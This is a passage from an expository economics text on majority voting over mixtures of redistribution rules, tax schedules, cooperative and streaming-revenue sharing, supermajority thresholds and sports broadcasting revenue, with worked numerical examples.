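Both conditions guarantee a majority winner, but neither is necessary. For example, the fourth option v wins even though x, y and z form Condorcet's cycle. The three voters' rankings are neither single-peaked nor single-crossing, because either property would still hold after v was removed and would rule out the cycle among the other three. In *Top monotonicity*, Barberà and Moreno (2011) describe a weaker condition that covers both single-peaked and single-crossing preferences and still makes the median favourite a winner.

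Sometimes voters can be ordered only within groups. Clearwater and colleagues mention a state that subsidises families with children. Income alone does not order the voters there, since a well-paid parent of five may want higher taxes than a worse-paid person without children. But among people with the same income, those with more children want higher taxes. De Donder studies electorates that divide into groups like this and gives conditions under which a Condorcet winner exists even though preferences are single-crossing only within each group.

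## Mixtures of two rules and the threshold that splits the voters

Flat taxes with an equal grant are mixtures of laissez-faire and full redistribution, and a majority vote among them has a winner whatever people earn. The same is true of mixtures of any other two rules. Comparing what each voter gets under the two rules is enough to find the winner, without a theorem about orderings.

### Each voter's amount follows a straight line

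Take two rules, P and Q, and give P the weight δ and Q the weight 1 − δ. A voter who would get p under P and q under Q then gets

δp + (1 − δ)q = q + δ(p − q).

As δ rises from 0 to 1, this amount changes linearly from q to p. Voters with p > q therefore want δ = 1, those with p < q want δ = 0, and those with p = q are indifferent.

When voters choose between two mixtures, a voter's gain from the one with more weight on P is the difference between the two weights times (p − q). This gain has the same sign as p − q, so every vote between two mixtures divides the voters exactly as a vote between P and Q would. Economists call this division a threshold partition when it depends on whether some figure, such as a voter's income, is below, at or above a cut-off.

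If more than half of the voters get more from P, then P beats every other mixture and is the only majority winner. If more than half get more from Q, then Q is the only majority winner. If neither group contains more than half of the voters, no mixture beats another by majority, so every mixture is a majority winner.

P and Q need not be fair, and how much voters value extra money doesn't affect how they rank the mixtures, as long as they prefer more to less. But p and q must not change with δ. This condition fails if people work less when taxes are high.

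The argument also applies when the range of weights is restricted. If a constitution requires δ to lie between 0.3 and 0.8, a majority that prefers P will choose 0.8 and a majority that prefers Q will choose 0.3. Majority voting therefore selects one of the limits, even though they are meant to guard against extreme results.

### Three redistribution rules

Martínez and Moreno-Ternero apply this to three rules. A person with income y and need z gets y under laissez-faire, ȳ under full redistribution and z + (ȳ − z̄) under need-adjusted full redistribution, where ȳ and z̄ are the group's mean income and mean need.

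With needs set aside, equal treatment of equals, additivity and the condition on small changes left only combinations of laissez-faire and full redistribution. With needs, they leave combinations of all three rules, because the simple problems with a single earner now come in two kinds: the earner needs either nothing or exactly what they earn. A rule is fully described by what that earner keeps in the two cases:

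| | Sole earner needs nothing | Sole earner needs all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | Keeps everything | Keeps everything |
| Full redistribution | Gets an equal share | Gets an equal share |
| Need-adjusted full redistribution | Gets an equal share | Keeps everything |

Any two of the rules share a property that the remaining rule lacks, so only those two satisfy a principle that requires it.

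Laissez-faire and full redistribution both ignore needs. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero derive this from the principle that when a person's need rises, neither that person nor anyone whose income net of need is no larger than theirs should lose. If only one person earns income and their need rises from zero to the whole of that income, everyone else's net income is no larger than theirs, so nobody may lose. Total income is unchanged, so nobody can gain either, and the allocation stays the same.

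When everyone's income covers their own need, laissez-faire and need-adjusted redistribution both cover each person's need. If one person earns all the income and needs all of it, a mixture with this property must let that person keep everything, so it cannot put any weight on full redistribution.

When everyone's income covers their need, full and need-adjusted redistribution both guarantee each person at least an equal share of the income left after all needs are met. If, in addition, there is only one earner and that person needs nothing, the guarantee is an equal share of the whole income, which laissez-faire does not provide.

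In each case one number remains undetermined, and milder principles restrict it to between an equal share and the whole. For the two pairs that include laissez-faire, one such principle requires that people with equal needs keep their order of income. A group that adopts one of these sets of principles can therefore choose only among the mixtures of one pair of rules.

Each pair also corresponds to a kind of tax. Mixing laissez-faire with need-adjusted redistribution amounts to a flat tax on income net of need, at rate 1 − δ, with the proceeds shared equally. Mixing full with need-adjusted redistribution pools all income, and the vote decides only how much extra goes to people with above-average needs.

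### Three thresholds

Subtracting one formula from another gives the cut-off for each pair:

| Mixtures of | Cut-off | Voters below it prefer | Voters above it prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire and full redistribution | Mean income | Full redistribution | Laissez-faire |
| Laissez-faire and need-adjusted redistribution | Mean income net of need | Need-adjusted redistribution | Laissez-faire |
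| Full and need-adjusted redistribution | Mean need | Full redistribution | Need-adjusted redistribution |

Martínez and Moreno-Ternero prove one proposition for each row. If more than half of the voters are below the cut-off, or more than half above it, the rule they prefer is the only majority winner. Otherwise every mixture in the family is a majority winner.

Needs don't affect how people vote between laissez-faire and full redistribution. When the vote is between full and need-adjusted redistribution, a rich person and a poor person with the same need are on the same side, because both rules pool all income.

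To see how the cut-offs work together, suppose that Ines earns 14 and needs 1, Jon earns 4 and needs 4, and Kay earns 12 and needs 10:

| | Ines | Jon | Kay | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, and amount under laissez-faire | 14 | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| Need | 1 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Income net of need | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Full redistribution | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Need-adjusted redistribution | 6 | 9 | 15 | 10 |

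Ines and Kay earn more than the mean, so laissez-faire wins among its mixtures with full redistribution. Kay's needs take up most of her income, however, and both she and Jon have below-average net incomes, so need-adjusted redistribution wins among its mixtures with laissez-faire. Ines and Jon have below-average needs, so full redistribution wins among its mixtures with need-adjusted redistribution.

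Which of these results the three people get depends on the principles they adopt before the vote. Ines does best under the principles behind the first pair, which leave her with 14, Kay under those behind the second, which give her 15, and Jon under those behind the third, which give him 10. They couldn't choose the principles by majority vote either, because laissez-faire, full redistribution and need-adjusted redistribution form a majority cycle here.

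Other groups have no such conflict. Among Ana, Ben and Cleo, for example, full redistribution beats both of the other rules.

Martínez and Moreno-Ternero also give figures that determine the cut-offs for a real population. They use a 2015 Eurostat survey of 271,748 European households and count spending on items such as food, clothing, housing costs, health, transport and education as need. The mean income was about 25,050 euros a year and the mean need about 13,830, which leaves about 11,220 net. If these households voted as one electorate, a household with an income of 24,000 euros and needs of 10,000 would favour full redistribution over laissez-faire, because its income is below the mean, but laissez-faire over need-adjusted redistribution, because its net income of 14,000 is above the mean. The two economists acknowledge that deciding which items count as needs is partly a matter of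 judgement. Each change in the list moves two of the three cut-offs.

### The winner is always at one end

Martínez and Moreno-Ternero describe the mixtures as compromises between two rules, but majority voting never selects one particular compromise. Either one of the two original rules is the only winner, or every mixture is a winner.

In two of the families, the rules at the ends are also the most and least equal available. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero compare allocations by the Lorenz criterion, under which one allocation is more equal than another if the poorest person has at least as much, the two poorest together have at least as much, and so on up the scale. By this criterion, putting more weight on full redistribution always makes the outcome more equal, whether the other rule is laissez-faire or need-adjusted redistribution.

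Mixtures of laissez-faire and need-adjusted redistribution have no such ranking. In one of the paper's examples, three people have incomes of 2, 2 and 10 and needs of 1, 4 and 0. A weight of one third on laissez-faire gives them 3.33, 5.33 and 5.33, and a weight of one tenth gives them 3.8, 6.5 and 3.7. The smallest amount is larger in the second allocation, but the two smallest amounts add up to more in the first.

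A small change in incomes can switch the majority winner from one rule to the other. Suppose Rosa earns 14, Sam 9 and Tess 7, and they vote on mixtures of laissez-faire and full redistribution. The mean is 10, so Sam and Tess choose full redistribution and everyone gets 10. If Sam earns 2 more and Tess 2 less, the mean is still 10, but Sam is now above it and votes with Rosa for laissez-faire. Tess's final income falls by 5, although she earns only 2 less, and Rosa's rises by 4, although she earns the same as before. A shift of just over 1 from Tess to Sam would be enough, since it only has to put Sam above the mean. If he earns exactly 10, he is indifferent and every mixture is a majority winner.

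Under each rule in the family, small changes in the data cause only small changes in the amounts, but this is no longer true when voters choose the rule. Voting also violates additivity, which was meant to make the accounting period irrelevant. If the three earn 14, 9 and 7 in one year and 14, 11 and 5 in the next, annual votes give Sam 10 and then 11, or 21 in all. Over the two years he has earned 20, which is the mean, so any single mixture applied to the combined incomes would give him 20.

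A voter can end up with less by earning more. With incomes of 14, 11 and 5, Rosa keeps her 14. If she earned 20, the mean would rise to 12, Sam would fall below it and side with Tess, and Rosa would end up with 12. She would do better to earn 16, which leaves Sam above the mean. In a large electorate no single income moves the mean this much, but a general rise in top incomes can still push people in the middle below it.

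The result of the vote also doesn't depend on how unequal incomes are, only on how many people are on each side of the mean. With incomes of 15, 14 and 1, two people are above the mean of 10, so laissez-faire wins and the poorest person is left with 1.

These reversals matter less where one side has a large and stable majority. In most countries, many more people earn below the mean than above it, because a few very high incomes pull the mean up. But the model then predicts full redistribution in those countries, which is not what democracies choose.

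### Foley's flat taxes

Duncan Foley reached this prediction in 1967. In his model, as Kramer and Snyder (1983), in *Fairness, Self-Interest, and the Politics of the Progressive Income Tax*, summarise it, incomes are fixed and everyone pays a lump sum plus a constant fraction β of their income. The lump sum may be negative, which makes it a grant. If the government needs r per person, the lump sum has to be r − βȳ for the budget to balance, and a person with income y keeps

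(1 − β)y + βȳ − r.

This tax is a mixture of two rules. At β = 0 everyone pays the same tax r, and at β = 1 everyone keeps the same amount, ȳ − r. People with incomes below the mean prefer β = 1, so if they are more than half of the voters, the winning tax equalises after-tax incomes. The size of the government's budget does not affect this result, since r is the same for every β.

Kramer and Snyder call full equalisation an empirically implausible result. In the democracies they survey, the share of income paid in tax rises only mildly with income, and redistribution stops far short of equality. They consider fixed incomes one unrealistic assumption of the model, because it means that heavy redistribution never reduces the total to be shared.

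Moreno-Ternero notes that Foley's result also covers flat taxes that exempt income up to some level and pay no grants. Foley argued mostly in words, and Gouveia and Oliver (1996) later treated the model formally in *Voting over flat taxes in an endowment economy*. They found that, contrary to what Foley had presumed, voters' preferences over exemptions and rates are not single-peaked, but they proved that a majority winner still exists.

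A small example shows how preferences can fail to be single-peaked. Two people earn 10 each, one earns 40 and one earns 60, and the government needs 12 in total:

| Exemption | Tax rate above it | Each person earning 10 pays | Person earning 40 pays | Person earning 60 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 15% | 0 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The person earning 40 likes the middle schedule least. Raising the exemption first moves the tax burden from the two low earners onto the people earning 40 and 60, and then from the person earning 40 onto the one earning 60.

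A winner exists because, in a vote between two schedules, the supporters of each occupy an unbroken stretch of the income scale. Of two schedules that raise the same revenue, the one with the higher exemption must have the higher rate. People exempt under both are indifferent, those in a stretch above them pay less under the higher exemption, and those further up pay more. When one of the schedules is the median earner's favorite, the other's supporters do not include the median earner, so they all lie on one side of that person and cannot be more than half of the voters.

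In this version too, a winner lies at one end of the range of exemptions. As the exemption rises, a person's tax either falls throughout, rises throughout, or rises and then falls. It is therefore lowest either with no exemption or with the highest exemption that still raises the revenue, where the rate above the exemption is 100 per cent. If Ana, Ben and Cleo need to raise 60 from incomes of 10, 20 and 60, Ben, the median earner, keeps 6.67 with no exemption and 10 with an exemption of 10 and a rate of 100 per cent above it. The second schedule wins among flat taxes with an exemption, but it loses once people may propose any bracket tax.

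### Sharing the product of a cooperative

The members of a cooperative jointly own the means of production and must decide how to share what they produce. Corchón and Puy (1998), in *Individual rationality and voting in cooperative production*, study mixtures of three sharing rules. The proportional rule divides the product in proportion to the work each member does. The equal share rule gives everyone the same amount. The equal benefit rule pays a wage per unit of work equal to what one more unit would add to the product, and divides the rest equally.

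They ask which mixtures always allow an efficient outcome in which nobody is worse off than if they had neither worked nor received anything. Equal shares fail this test. When every hour of work adds the same amount to the product, a member who works much harder than the others gives them most of what that work produces, and may be better off not working. When hours are equally productive in this way, a rule that passes the test has to pay in proportion to work. The equal benefit rule does so because wages use up the whole product and leave nothing to divide. This leaves a family of mixtures of the proportional and equal benefit rules.

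Suppose Ana works 1 day, Ben 2 and Cleo 6. Together they produce 90, and extra work would add to this at a rate of 5 a day. The proportional rule pays 10 a day, so they get 10, 20 and 60. The equal benefit rule pays a wage of 5 a day, which uses 45, and splits the remaining 45 equally, so they get 20, 25 and 45. Compared with the equal benefit rule, the proportional rule gives a person 5 more for each day they work above the mean of 3, and 5 less for each day below it. Ana and Ben work less than the mean, so the equal benefit rule wins by two votes to one.

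In the general result that Martínez and Moreno-Ternero describe, a majority of the members chooses one of the two rules outright. Their choice depends on how unevenly the work is distributed, much as clubs' choice in a sports league depends on how audiences are distributed.

The straight line bends when members choose how much to work after the vote, because the weight they vote for then changes the product as well as its division. Torregrosa (2018), in *On the endogenous determination of the degree of meritocracy in large cooperatives*, has workers with different amounts of wealth vote on a mixture of proportional and equal sharing and then decide how much to work. If the median worker is less wealthy than the average, the workers give less weight to proportional pay than would be best for the cooperative as a whole. Beviá and Corchón (2018), in *Meritocracy, efficiency, incentives and voting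 in cooperative production*, review this literature and list three limits on rewarding work. Members may vote for an inefficient scheme that pays them more, and strong rewards can lead people to work too much and to sabotage one another.

### Two ways to pay musicians

Music streaming platforms typically pass on about 70 per cent of their subscription revenue to artists and divide it in one of two ways. The pro-rata rule puts all subscriptions into one pool and pays the same amount for every stream. The user-centric rule divides each subscriber's payment among the artists that subscriber listened to.

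*Monotonicity in streaming problems* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2026) gives an example with two subscribers who each contribute 1. One plays artist 1 ten times and artist 2 twenty times. The other plays artist 3 seventy times.

| | Artist 1 | Artist 2 | Artist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Pro-rata | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| User-centric | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, proposes that platforms mix the two rules, with weight α on pro-rata and 1 − α on user-centric. The artists don't vote in either paper, but the straight-line argument applies if each has one vote. Artists 1 and 2 get more from the user-centric rule, so it beats every other mixture by two votes to one.

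The cut-off is again a mean. Under pro-rata, each of the 100 streams earns 0.02. Under the user-centric rule, a stream earns 0.033 if it comes from the subscriber who played 30 songs and 0.014 if it comes from the one who played 70. The average over all 100 streams is also 0.02. Artists prefer the user-centric rule if their own streams earn more than 0.02 on average under it, which happens when their fans listen relatively little. Popularity alone does not determine this preference, since a star with many occasional listeners can prefer the same rule as an unknown musician.

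A majority can also prefer pro-rata. Suppose one subscriber plays artist 1 ten times, while the other plays artist 2 thirty times and artist 3 forty times. Pro-rata pays artists 1, 2 and 3 0.25, 0.75 and 1 respectively, and the user-centric rule pays them 1, 0.43 and 0.57. Artists 2 and 3 share the heavier listener, so they earn more under pro-rata and vote for it.

Yu mixes the rules to deter fraud. Under pro-rata, an artist can pay for fake subscribers who stream the artist's songs around the clock to draw money from the common pool. Under the user-centric rule, a fake subscriber brings in at most the artists' share of one subscription, which is less than the subscription costs. Yu proves that a low enough weight on pro-rata makes honesty the best choice for every artist, whatever the others do.

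The highest safe weight on pro-rata depends on how many fake streams go undetected. Suppose artists receive 70 per cent of subscription revenue, a fake subscriber costs 1.05 times a normal subscription, and the platform fails to notice fake subscribers who stream twice as much as the average user. If some artists have almost no real listeners, the highest safe weight under Yu's formula is one half.

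Self-interested artists would not choose that weight if they could vote for any weight from 0 to 1 and a majority preferred one of the two rules, so the platform would have to impose the limit. A majority that preferred pro-rata would then vote for one half, and a majority that preferred the user-centric rule would still vote for 0.

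## Mixtures of three or more rules and the case for larger majorities

A group that wants to respect earnings, needs and equality may not be satisfied with mixtures of only two rules. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero calculate a compromise among their three rules for European households, with a weight of 0.3 on laissez-faire, 0.4 on full redistribution and 0.3 on need-adjusted redistribution. Such a mixture has two free weights instead of one, since the third follows from the other two, and that is enough for majority voting to produce cycles again.

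### Three voters and a triangle

Ines, Jon and Kay earn 14, 4 and 12 and need 1, 4 and 10. Their majority votes already produce a cycle over the three original rules. Laissez-faire beats full redistribution, full redistribution beats need-adjusted redistribution, and need-adjusted redistribution beats laissez-faire.

The mixtures of the three rules form a triangle. Each corner is one of the rules, the points along an edge are mixtures of two rules, and the points inside give some weight to all three. If l is the weight on laissez-faire and a the weight on need-adjusted redistribution, the amounts are:

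- Ines: 10 + 4l − 4a
- Jon: 10 − 6l − a
- Kay: 10 + 2l + 5a

The numbers in front of l and a show what each person gains when weight moves from full redistribution to one of the other rules. They are the same everywhere in the triangle, so a shift that helps Ines at one point helps her at every point. Starting from the compromise with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, three small shifts have these effects:

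| Mixture | Ines | Jon | Kay | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting compromise | 10 | 7.9 | 12.1 | |
| Move 0.1 from full redistribution to laissez-faire | 10.4 | 7.3 | 12.3 | Ines and Kay |
| Move 0.1 from laissez-faire to need-adjusted redistribution | 9.2 | 8.4 | 12.4 | Jon and Kay |
| Move 0.1 from need-adjusted to full redistribution | 10.4 | 8.0 | 11.6 | Ines and Jon |

Every mixture puts some weight on at least one rule, and for each rule, a majority wants to move weight from it to another rule. This is also true on the edges and at the corners. At the laissez-faire corner, for example, Jon and Kay want to move weight to need-adjusted redistribution. So the triangle has no majority winner. The same reasoning works for any number of rules. If each rule on a list loses to another rule on the list, with more than half of all voters against it, no mixture of them can win.

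Making the three shifts one after another leads back to the starting compromise, however small the shifts are. Confining the vote to moderate compromises therefore doesn't prevent cycles. If a constitution required a weight of at least 0.3 on each rule, majority voting would still cycle within the small triangle that remained. With only two rules, a similar requirement would make one end of the allowed range the winner.

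### When a rule wins over the whole triangle

This failure can occur without a cycle among the three original rules. Among Ana, Ben and Cleo, full redistribution beats each of the other two rules. But a mixture with one third of the weight on laissez-faire and two thirds on need-adjusted redistribution gives Ana 20, Ben 33.33 and Cleo 36.67, so Ben and Cleo prefer it to full redistribution, which gives everyone 30. Ben would lose from laissez-faire alone and Cleo from need-adjusted redistribution alone, but in the mixture each gains more from the other rule than they lose.

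No other mixture wins either. If laissez-faire has any weight, Ana and Ben prefer to move that weight to need-adjusted redistribution. If it has none, Ana and Cleo prefer to move weight from need-adjusted to full redistribution. That leaves only full redistribution, which loses to the mixture above.

Full redistribution does win if more than half of the people are below the mean in both income and need. Someone with income y and need z gets

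ȳ + l(y − ȳ) + a(z − z̄),

where ȳ and z̄ are the means. If y and z are both below their means, this is less than ȳ as soon as l or a is above zero. The same majority therefore votes for full redistribution against every other mixture, and it is the only majority winner. Laissez-faire or need-adjusted redistribution wins in the same way if more than half of the people prefer it to both of the other rules.

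The same people must make up both majorities. If 70 per cent of a population earn less than the mean and 70 per cent have needs below the mean, as few as 40 per cent may be below both. The overlap is larger if people with higher incomes also tend to have higher needs.

The exception also depends on the ban on negative weights, which equal treatment of equals, additivity and the condition on small changes do not impose. Without the ban, a majority below the mean in both respects would put a negative weight on laissez-faire and take still more from the others. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero conclude that the wider family that allows negative weights is too large to have majority winners, because in a large class of problems every rule in it loses to another. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2022) reach the same conclusion about a family of rules with two free numbers for sports leagues in *Decentralized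 revenue sharing from broadcasting sports*.

Voters can still settle on one policy when it involves several numbers, if their interests are aligned closely enough. *The Politics of Flat Taxes* (Carroll, Dolmas and Young, 2018) studies votes on systems of flat taxes in a standard macroeconomic model of inequality. The vote typically has a single outcome, with no tax on labour income, taxes on both capital income and consumption, and generally low transfers.

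### Who decides what is on the ballot

A group like Ines, Jon and Kay could avoid the triangle by voting only on mixtures of two rules. But whoever picked the two rules would also pick the result, because each pair makes a different person's favourite rule the winner. Ines, for example, would offer laissez-faire and full redistribution.

An organiser who may offer mixtures of any two points in the triangle has even more power. Suppose the organiser wants the compromise with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which gives the three people 10, 7.9 and 12.1. Moving 0.1 of the weight from laissez-faire to full redistribution changes the amounts to 9.6, 8.5 and 11.9, which is worse for Ines and Kay. If the organiser puts all mixtures of these two points to a vote, the original compromise wins. The organiser can do this for any point in the triangle, because some shift of weight from that point always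 makes two people worse off. The fact that every two-rule family has a majority winner is therefore weak evidence that the voters have decided anything.

The axioms reduce this freedom, since the principles that Martínez and Moreno-Ternero consider support only the three edges of the triangle. An organiser who has to defend the ballot by those principles has three choices instead of infinitely many. With Ines, Jon and Kay, however, the organiser can still make any of them win by choosing the right edge.

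A government can also control the vote less visibly, through its revenue target. Moreno-Ternero studies a family of income taxes with one free number and finds that any tax in it can win if the government sets the right target. An interest group or a corrupt politician could therefore push for a particular budget to get a preferred tax schedule, without mentioning the schedule.

The usual defence of restricted ballots comes from Campbell's (1975) *Income Distribution under Majority Rule and Alternative Taxation Criteria*. As Moreno-Ternero reports, Campbell argues that majority voting never operates alone, because constitutions and conventions always restrain it. This is a good answer to the complaint that economists get a winner only by imposing artificial limits. An unrestricted vote on how to divide money produces no winner, so the limits don't replace a more democratic alternative.

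Campbell's point does not show that any particular limit is fair, though. Fairness depends largely on who set the limit and what they knew. If a constitution allowed only mixtures of laissez-faire and full redistribution long before Ines had a job, nobody could have chosen that pair for her benefit. But a tax committee that picks a new pair every year, knowing the latest incomes, can choose the winner.

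### How large a majority prevents cycles

Instead of restricting the ballot, a group can require more than half of the votes to replace a rule. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out how many votes are enough. Suppose n people choose from a set of options, and replacing an option takes at least d votes. Greenberg calls an option a d-majority equilibrium if no other option is preferred to it by at least d people. His theorem makes three assumptions:

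- The set of options has m dimensions, meaning that m numbers can vary independently.
- It is compact, so it has no infinite stretches or missing boundary points, and convex, so it contains every mixture of any two of its members.
- Each person's preferences are continuous and convex. Small changes in an option cause no jumps in how people rank it, and a mixture of two options is never worse than both of them.

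Under these assumptions, a d-majority equilibrium exists for every combination of preferences if and only if d is greater than (m/(m + 1))n. Self-interested voters choosing among mixtures of rules meet these assumptions because the amount each voter receives changes linearly with the weights on the rules.

| What people vote on | Free numbers | Share of votes the challenger must need | Votes needed among 100 people |
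|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of two rules | 1 | More than 1/2 | 51 |
| Mixtures of three rules | 2 | More than 2/3 | 67 |
| Mixtures of four rules | 3 | More than 3/4 | 76 |
| Any division of a fixed sum among n people | n − 1 | More than (n − 1)/n, so everyone | 100 |

The first row is the ordinary case, where simple majority voting is enough. In the second row, Ines, Jon and Kay need more than two votes out of three, which means unanimity. If there were 33 people like each of them, each of the three shifts would win 66 votes out of 99, exactly two thirds, so stopping the cycle would take a threshold of 67. In the last row, the amounts must add up to the fixed sum, so n − 1 of them determine the last one. Greenberg's bound then matches the direct argument for this case, in which a proposal to take from one person and share the gain among the others wins n − 1 votes.

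Greenberg also has a version for a list of T separate options with no mixtures, where d must exceed ((T − 1)/T)n. The proof is short. Suppose every option loses to some other option that gets at least d votes. Moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats it must eventually produce a cycle of at most T steps. At each step, fewer than n/T people vote against the move or abstain, so fewer than n people do so over the whole cycle. At least one person therefore votes for every step. That person would prefer each option to the one before it around the cycle, and so prefer an option to itself, which is impossible.

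Smaller majorities can still form a cycle. If four equal groups of voters rank four rules abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, then a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, each with three quarters of the votes. The same construction with n rules gives a cycle in which each majority is (n − 1)/n of the votes. No fixed percentage below 100 therefore rules out cycles for every number of rules, as MacIver (2017) points out in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*

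### Why 64 per cent can be enough

Greenberg's bound allows for every pattern of disagreement, including electorates split into hostile groups. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, assume instead that voters are reasonably similar. They restrict both the preferences each person may have and how those preferences are distributed across the population. Under these restrictions, a 64 per cent majority rule eliminates all cycles.

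A simple case illustrates where the number comes from. Suppose policies differ in two respects, each voter prefers the policy closer to their own ideal, the ideals are spread evenly over a triangle, and the current policy is the average of those ideals. A rival policy can win only the voters on its own side of a line that passes close to this average. The line through the average that divides the voters most unevenly runs parallel to one side of the triangle, with 4/9 of the voters on one side and 5/9 on the other. The rival can therefore never win more than 5/9 of the votes, about 56 per cent.

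When ideals are spread evenly over a convex region, the largest possible share in m dimensions is 1 − (m/(m + 1))^m. This rises from 50 per cent in one dimension to about 58 per cent in three, and never exceeds about 63.2 per cent. Greenberg's bound is 75 per cent in three dimensions and approaches 100 per cent as m grows.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) prove a version of this result under more general conditions. Unlike Black's theorem, which concerns the median voter, theirs applies in several dimensions and shows that no rival can get 64 per cent of the votes against the mean voter's favourite.

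The theorem applies to every mixture in the triangle of redistribution rules. Someone with exactly the mean income and the mean need gets the mean income under all three rules, and so under every mixture of them, which makes every mixture a favourite of this mean voter. Plotting people by income and need gives the same result directly. Any change in the weights helps the people on one side of a straight line through the mean and hurts those on the other. If the population is spread evenly over a region without dents, no change can help more than 5/9 of people. A 64 per cent rule would then end the cycles by blocking every change, whichever mixture the group started with.

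The condition on the population may not hold for actual incomes. If the number of people falls exponentially as incomes rise, 63.2 per cent earn less than the mean, just under the required 64 per cent. If a few people have much higher incomes than that pattern implies, the share below the mean can exceed 64 per cent, and those below the mean could still vote to replace laissez-faire with full redistribution.

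### How often cycles would occur

Larger majorities might also be attractive if they made cycles very unlikely without ruling them out. Balasko and Crès (1997), in *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules*, describe an electorate by the share of voters who hold each possible ranking of k options. There are k! such rankings (6 for three options and 24 for four), and the model treats all combinations of shares as equally likely. If a change requires a share τ of the votes, the probability of a cycle is at most

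k! × ((1 − τ)/0.4714)^(k!).

When τ is above roughly 53 per cent, the fraction in brackets is below 1, so the exponent drives the bound towards zero as the number of options grows. Balasko and Crès conclude that cycles become rare above this threshold.

MacIver objects that the bound is uninformative when there are only a few options. With a 54 per cent rule, it is 5.18 for three options, 13.34 for four and 6.36 for five, all above the maximum possible probability of 1. It falls to 0.000016 for six. In his simulations, about 6 per cent of electorates with three options have a cycle under simple majority rule, and about a quarter of those cycles remain under a 54 per cent rule. To bring the share of electorates with a cycle below one in a thousand, the threshold has to be 59 per cent for three options or 57 per cent for four.

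Tovey (1997), in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*, shows that the result for many options is less encouraging than it looks. In the same model, cycles become rare for any threshold above one half, but only because support for the two options in a pair is nearly always close to even, so the electorate hardly ever prefers one to the other by the required margin. At exactly one half, where small differences count, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of options grows.

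These probabilities are also of little use for predicting votes on money. Self-interested people do not rank divisions of a sum at random, and someone who wants to change the current division can design a proposal that suits a majority. MacIver notes that his thresholds may fail if the population does not fit the uniform model, which no population does, or if somebody chooses the options to manipulate the voters. An electorate split equally among people like Ines, Jon and Kay would always cycle under a 60 per cent rule.

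### What a larger majority costs

Raising the threshold makes more rules unbeaten, sometimes all of them. Suppose nine people vote on the triangle, three with the same data as Ines, three with Jon's and three with Kay's, and a change needs seven votes. Because the total is fixed, no change can help all three types, so a proposal can get at most six votes. Every mixture is therefore unbeaten, and the group keeps whichever one it already has.

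This cost arises even where simple majority voting works well. If 60 people out of 100 earn less than the mean and the other 40 earn more, full redistribution beats laissez-faire and every mixture of the two under simple majority voting. If replacing a rule takes 67 votes, neither side has enough, so the group keeps whichever rule it starts with, whether that is laissez-faire or full redistribution. Whoever chooses the starting rule now has the power that the organiser of the ballot had before.

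The outcome can also shift towards people with stronger views when a group has no rule to fall back on. Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, studies a committee that keeps voting between two options until one has enough votes, though each delay leaves it worse off. The median voter decides when a simple majority is enough, but a more extreme voter decides when the committee requires a larger majority.

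Requiring unanimity to change how a fixed sum is divided protects every division that hands out all the money, however unequal it is. If Cleo starts with all 90, she can refuse any other division that Ana and Ben propose. If the three start with 30 each, the same rule protects Ana and Ben from the chair, who needed only two successive votes under simple majority rule to raise Cleo's share to 89.

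## Clubs voting on how to share broadcasting revenue

Sports leagues can use both remedies for cycles. They can fix in advance what a sharing formula may take into account and require more than a simple majority to change it. The English Premier League, for example, requires 14 of its 20 clubs to agree. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero study what clubs would choose by simple majority if the formula could depend only on how many people watch each match.

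### From audiences to amounts

The model starts from a table of the audience for each match. Each viewer brings in one unit of money, so the revenue to share equals the total audience. In the three-club league mentioned at the start, each pair of clubs meets twice. Each match between clubs 1 and 2 has 1.2 million viewers, each between clubs 1 and 3 has 1.03 million, and each between clubs 2 and 3 has 0.23 million. The six matches bring in 4.92 million.

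What each club deserves depends on why people watch, and the table does not record that. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero consider three possibilities:

- If people watch because they like football, whoever is playing, no club has a better claim than another. The uniform rule gives every club the same amount.
- If people watch because a particular pairing interests them, both clubs deserve equal credit. The equal-split rule divides each match's money in half between the two clubs that played.
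- If everyone who watches is a loyal fan who follows all four of one club's matches, then 1 million fans of club 1, 0.2 million of club 2 and 0.03 million of club 3 account for every figure in the table. The concede-and-divide rule gives each club the money its own fans bring in.

Concede-and-divide starts with the total audience of a club's matches and subtracts the average audience of the matches without that club, once for each other club. Club 1's matches have a total audience of 4.46 million, and the matches without it average 0.23 million. With two other clubs, it gets 4.46 − 2 × 0.23 = 4 million.

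| Millions | Club 1 | Club 2 | Club 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total audience of its matches | 4.46 | 2.86 | 2.52 |
| Uniform | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Equal-split | 2.23 | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Concede-and-divide | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The audiences in the top row add up to twice 4.92 million, because each viewer counts towards both clubs.

### Separate weights for home and away matches

Suppose the clubs agree only that the rule should be additive and anonymous. Anonymity means that the rule ignores clubs' names, so if two clubs swapped all their audiences, they would also swap their amounts. By additivity, a rule is fully described by how it divides the money from one viewer of one match. By anonymity, this division consists of an amount for the home club, an amount for the away club and an amount for each club that did not play. These must add up to one viewer's money, which leaves two free numbers.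 Each club therefore gets

m + x(h − m) + y(w − m),

where h is the audience of its home matches, w is the audience of its away matches and m is the league's total audience divided by the number of clubs. The weight x is the home club's advantage over a club that did not play, and y is the away club's advantage. The uniform rule has x = y = 0, and the equal-split rule has x = y = ½.

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero prove that this family has no majority voting equilibrium. In many leagues, this is because more than half of the clubs have home audiences on the same side of the mean, or more than half have away audiences on the same side of the mean. For example, if more than half have home audiences below the mean, they all gain when x falls, and x can always fall further.

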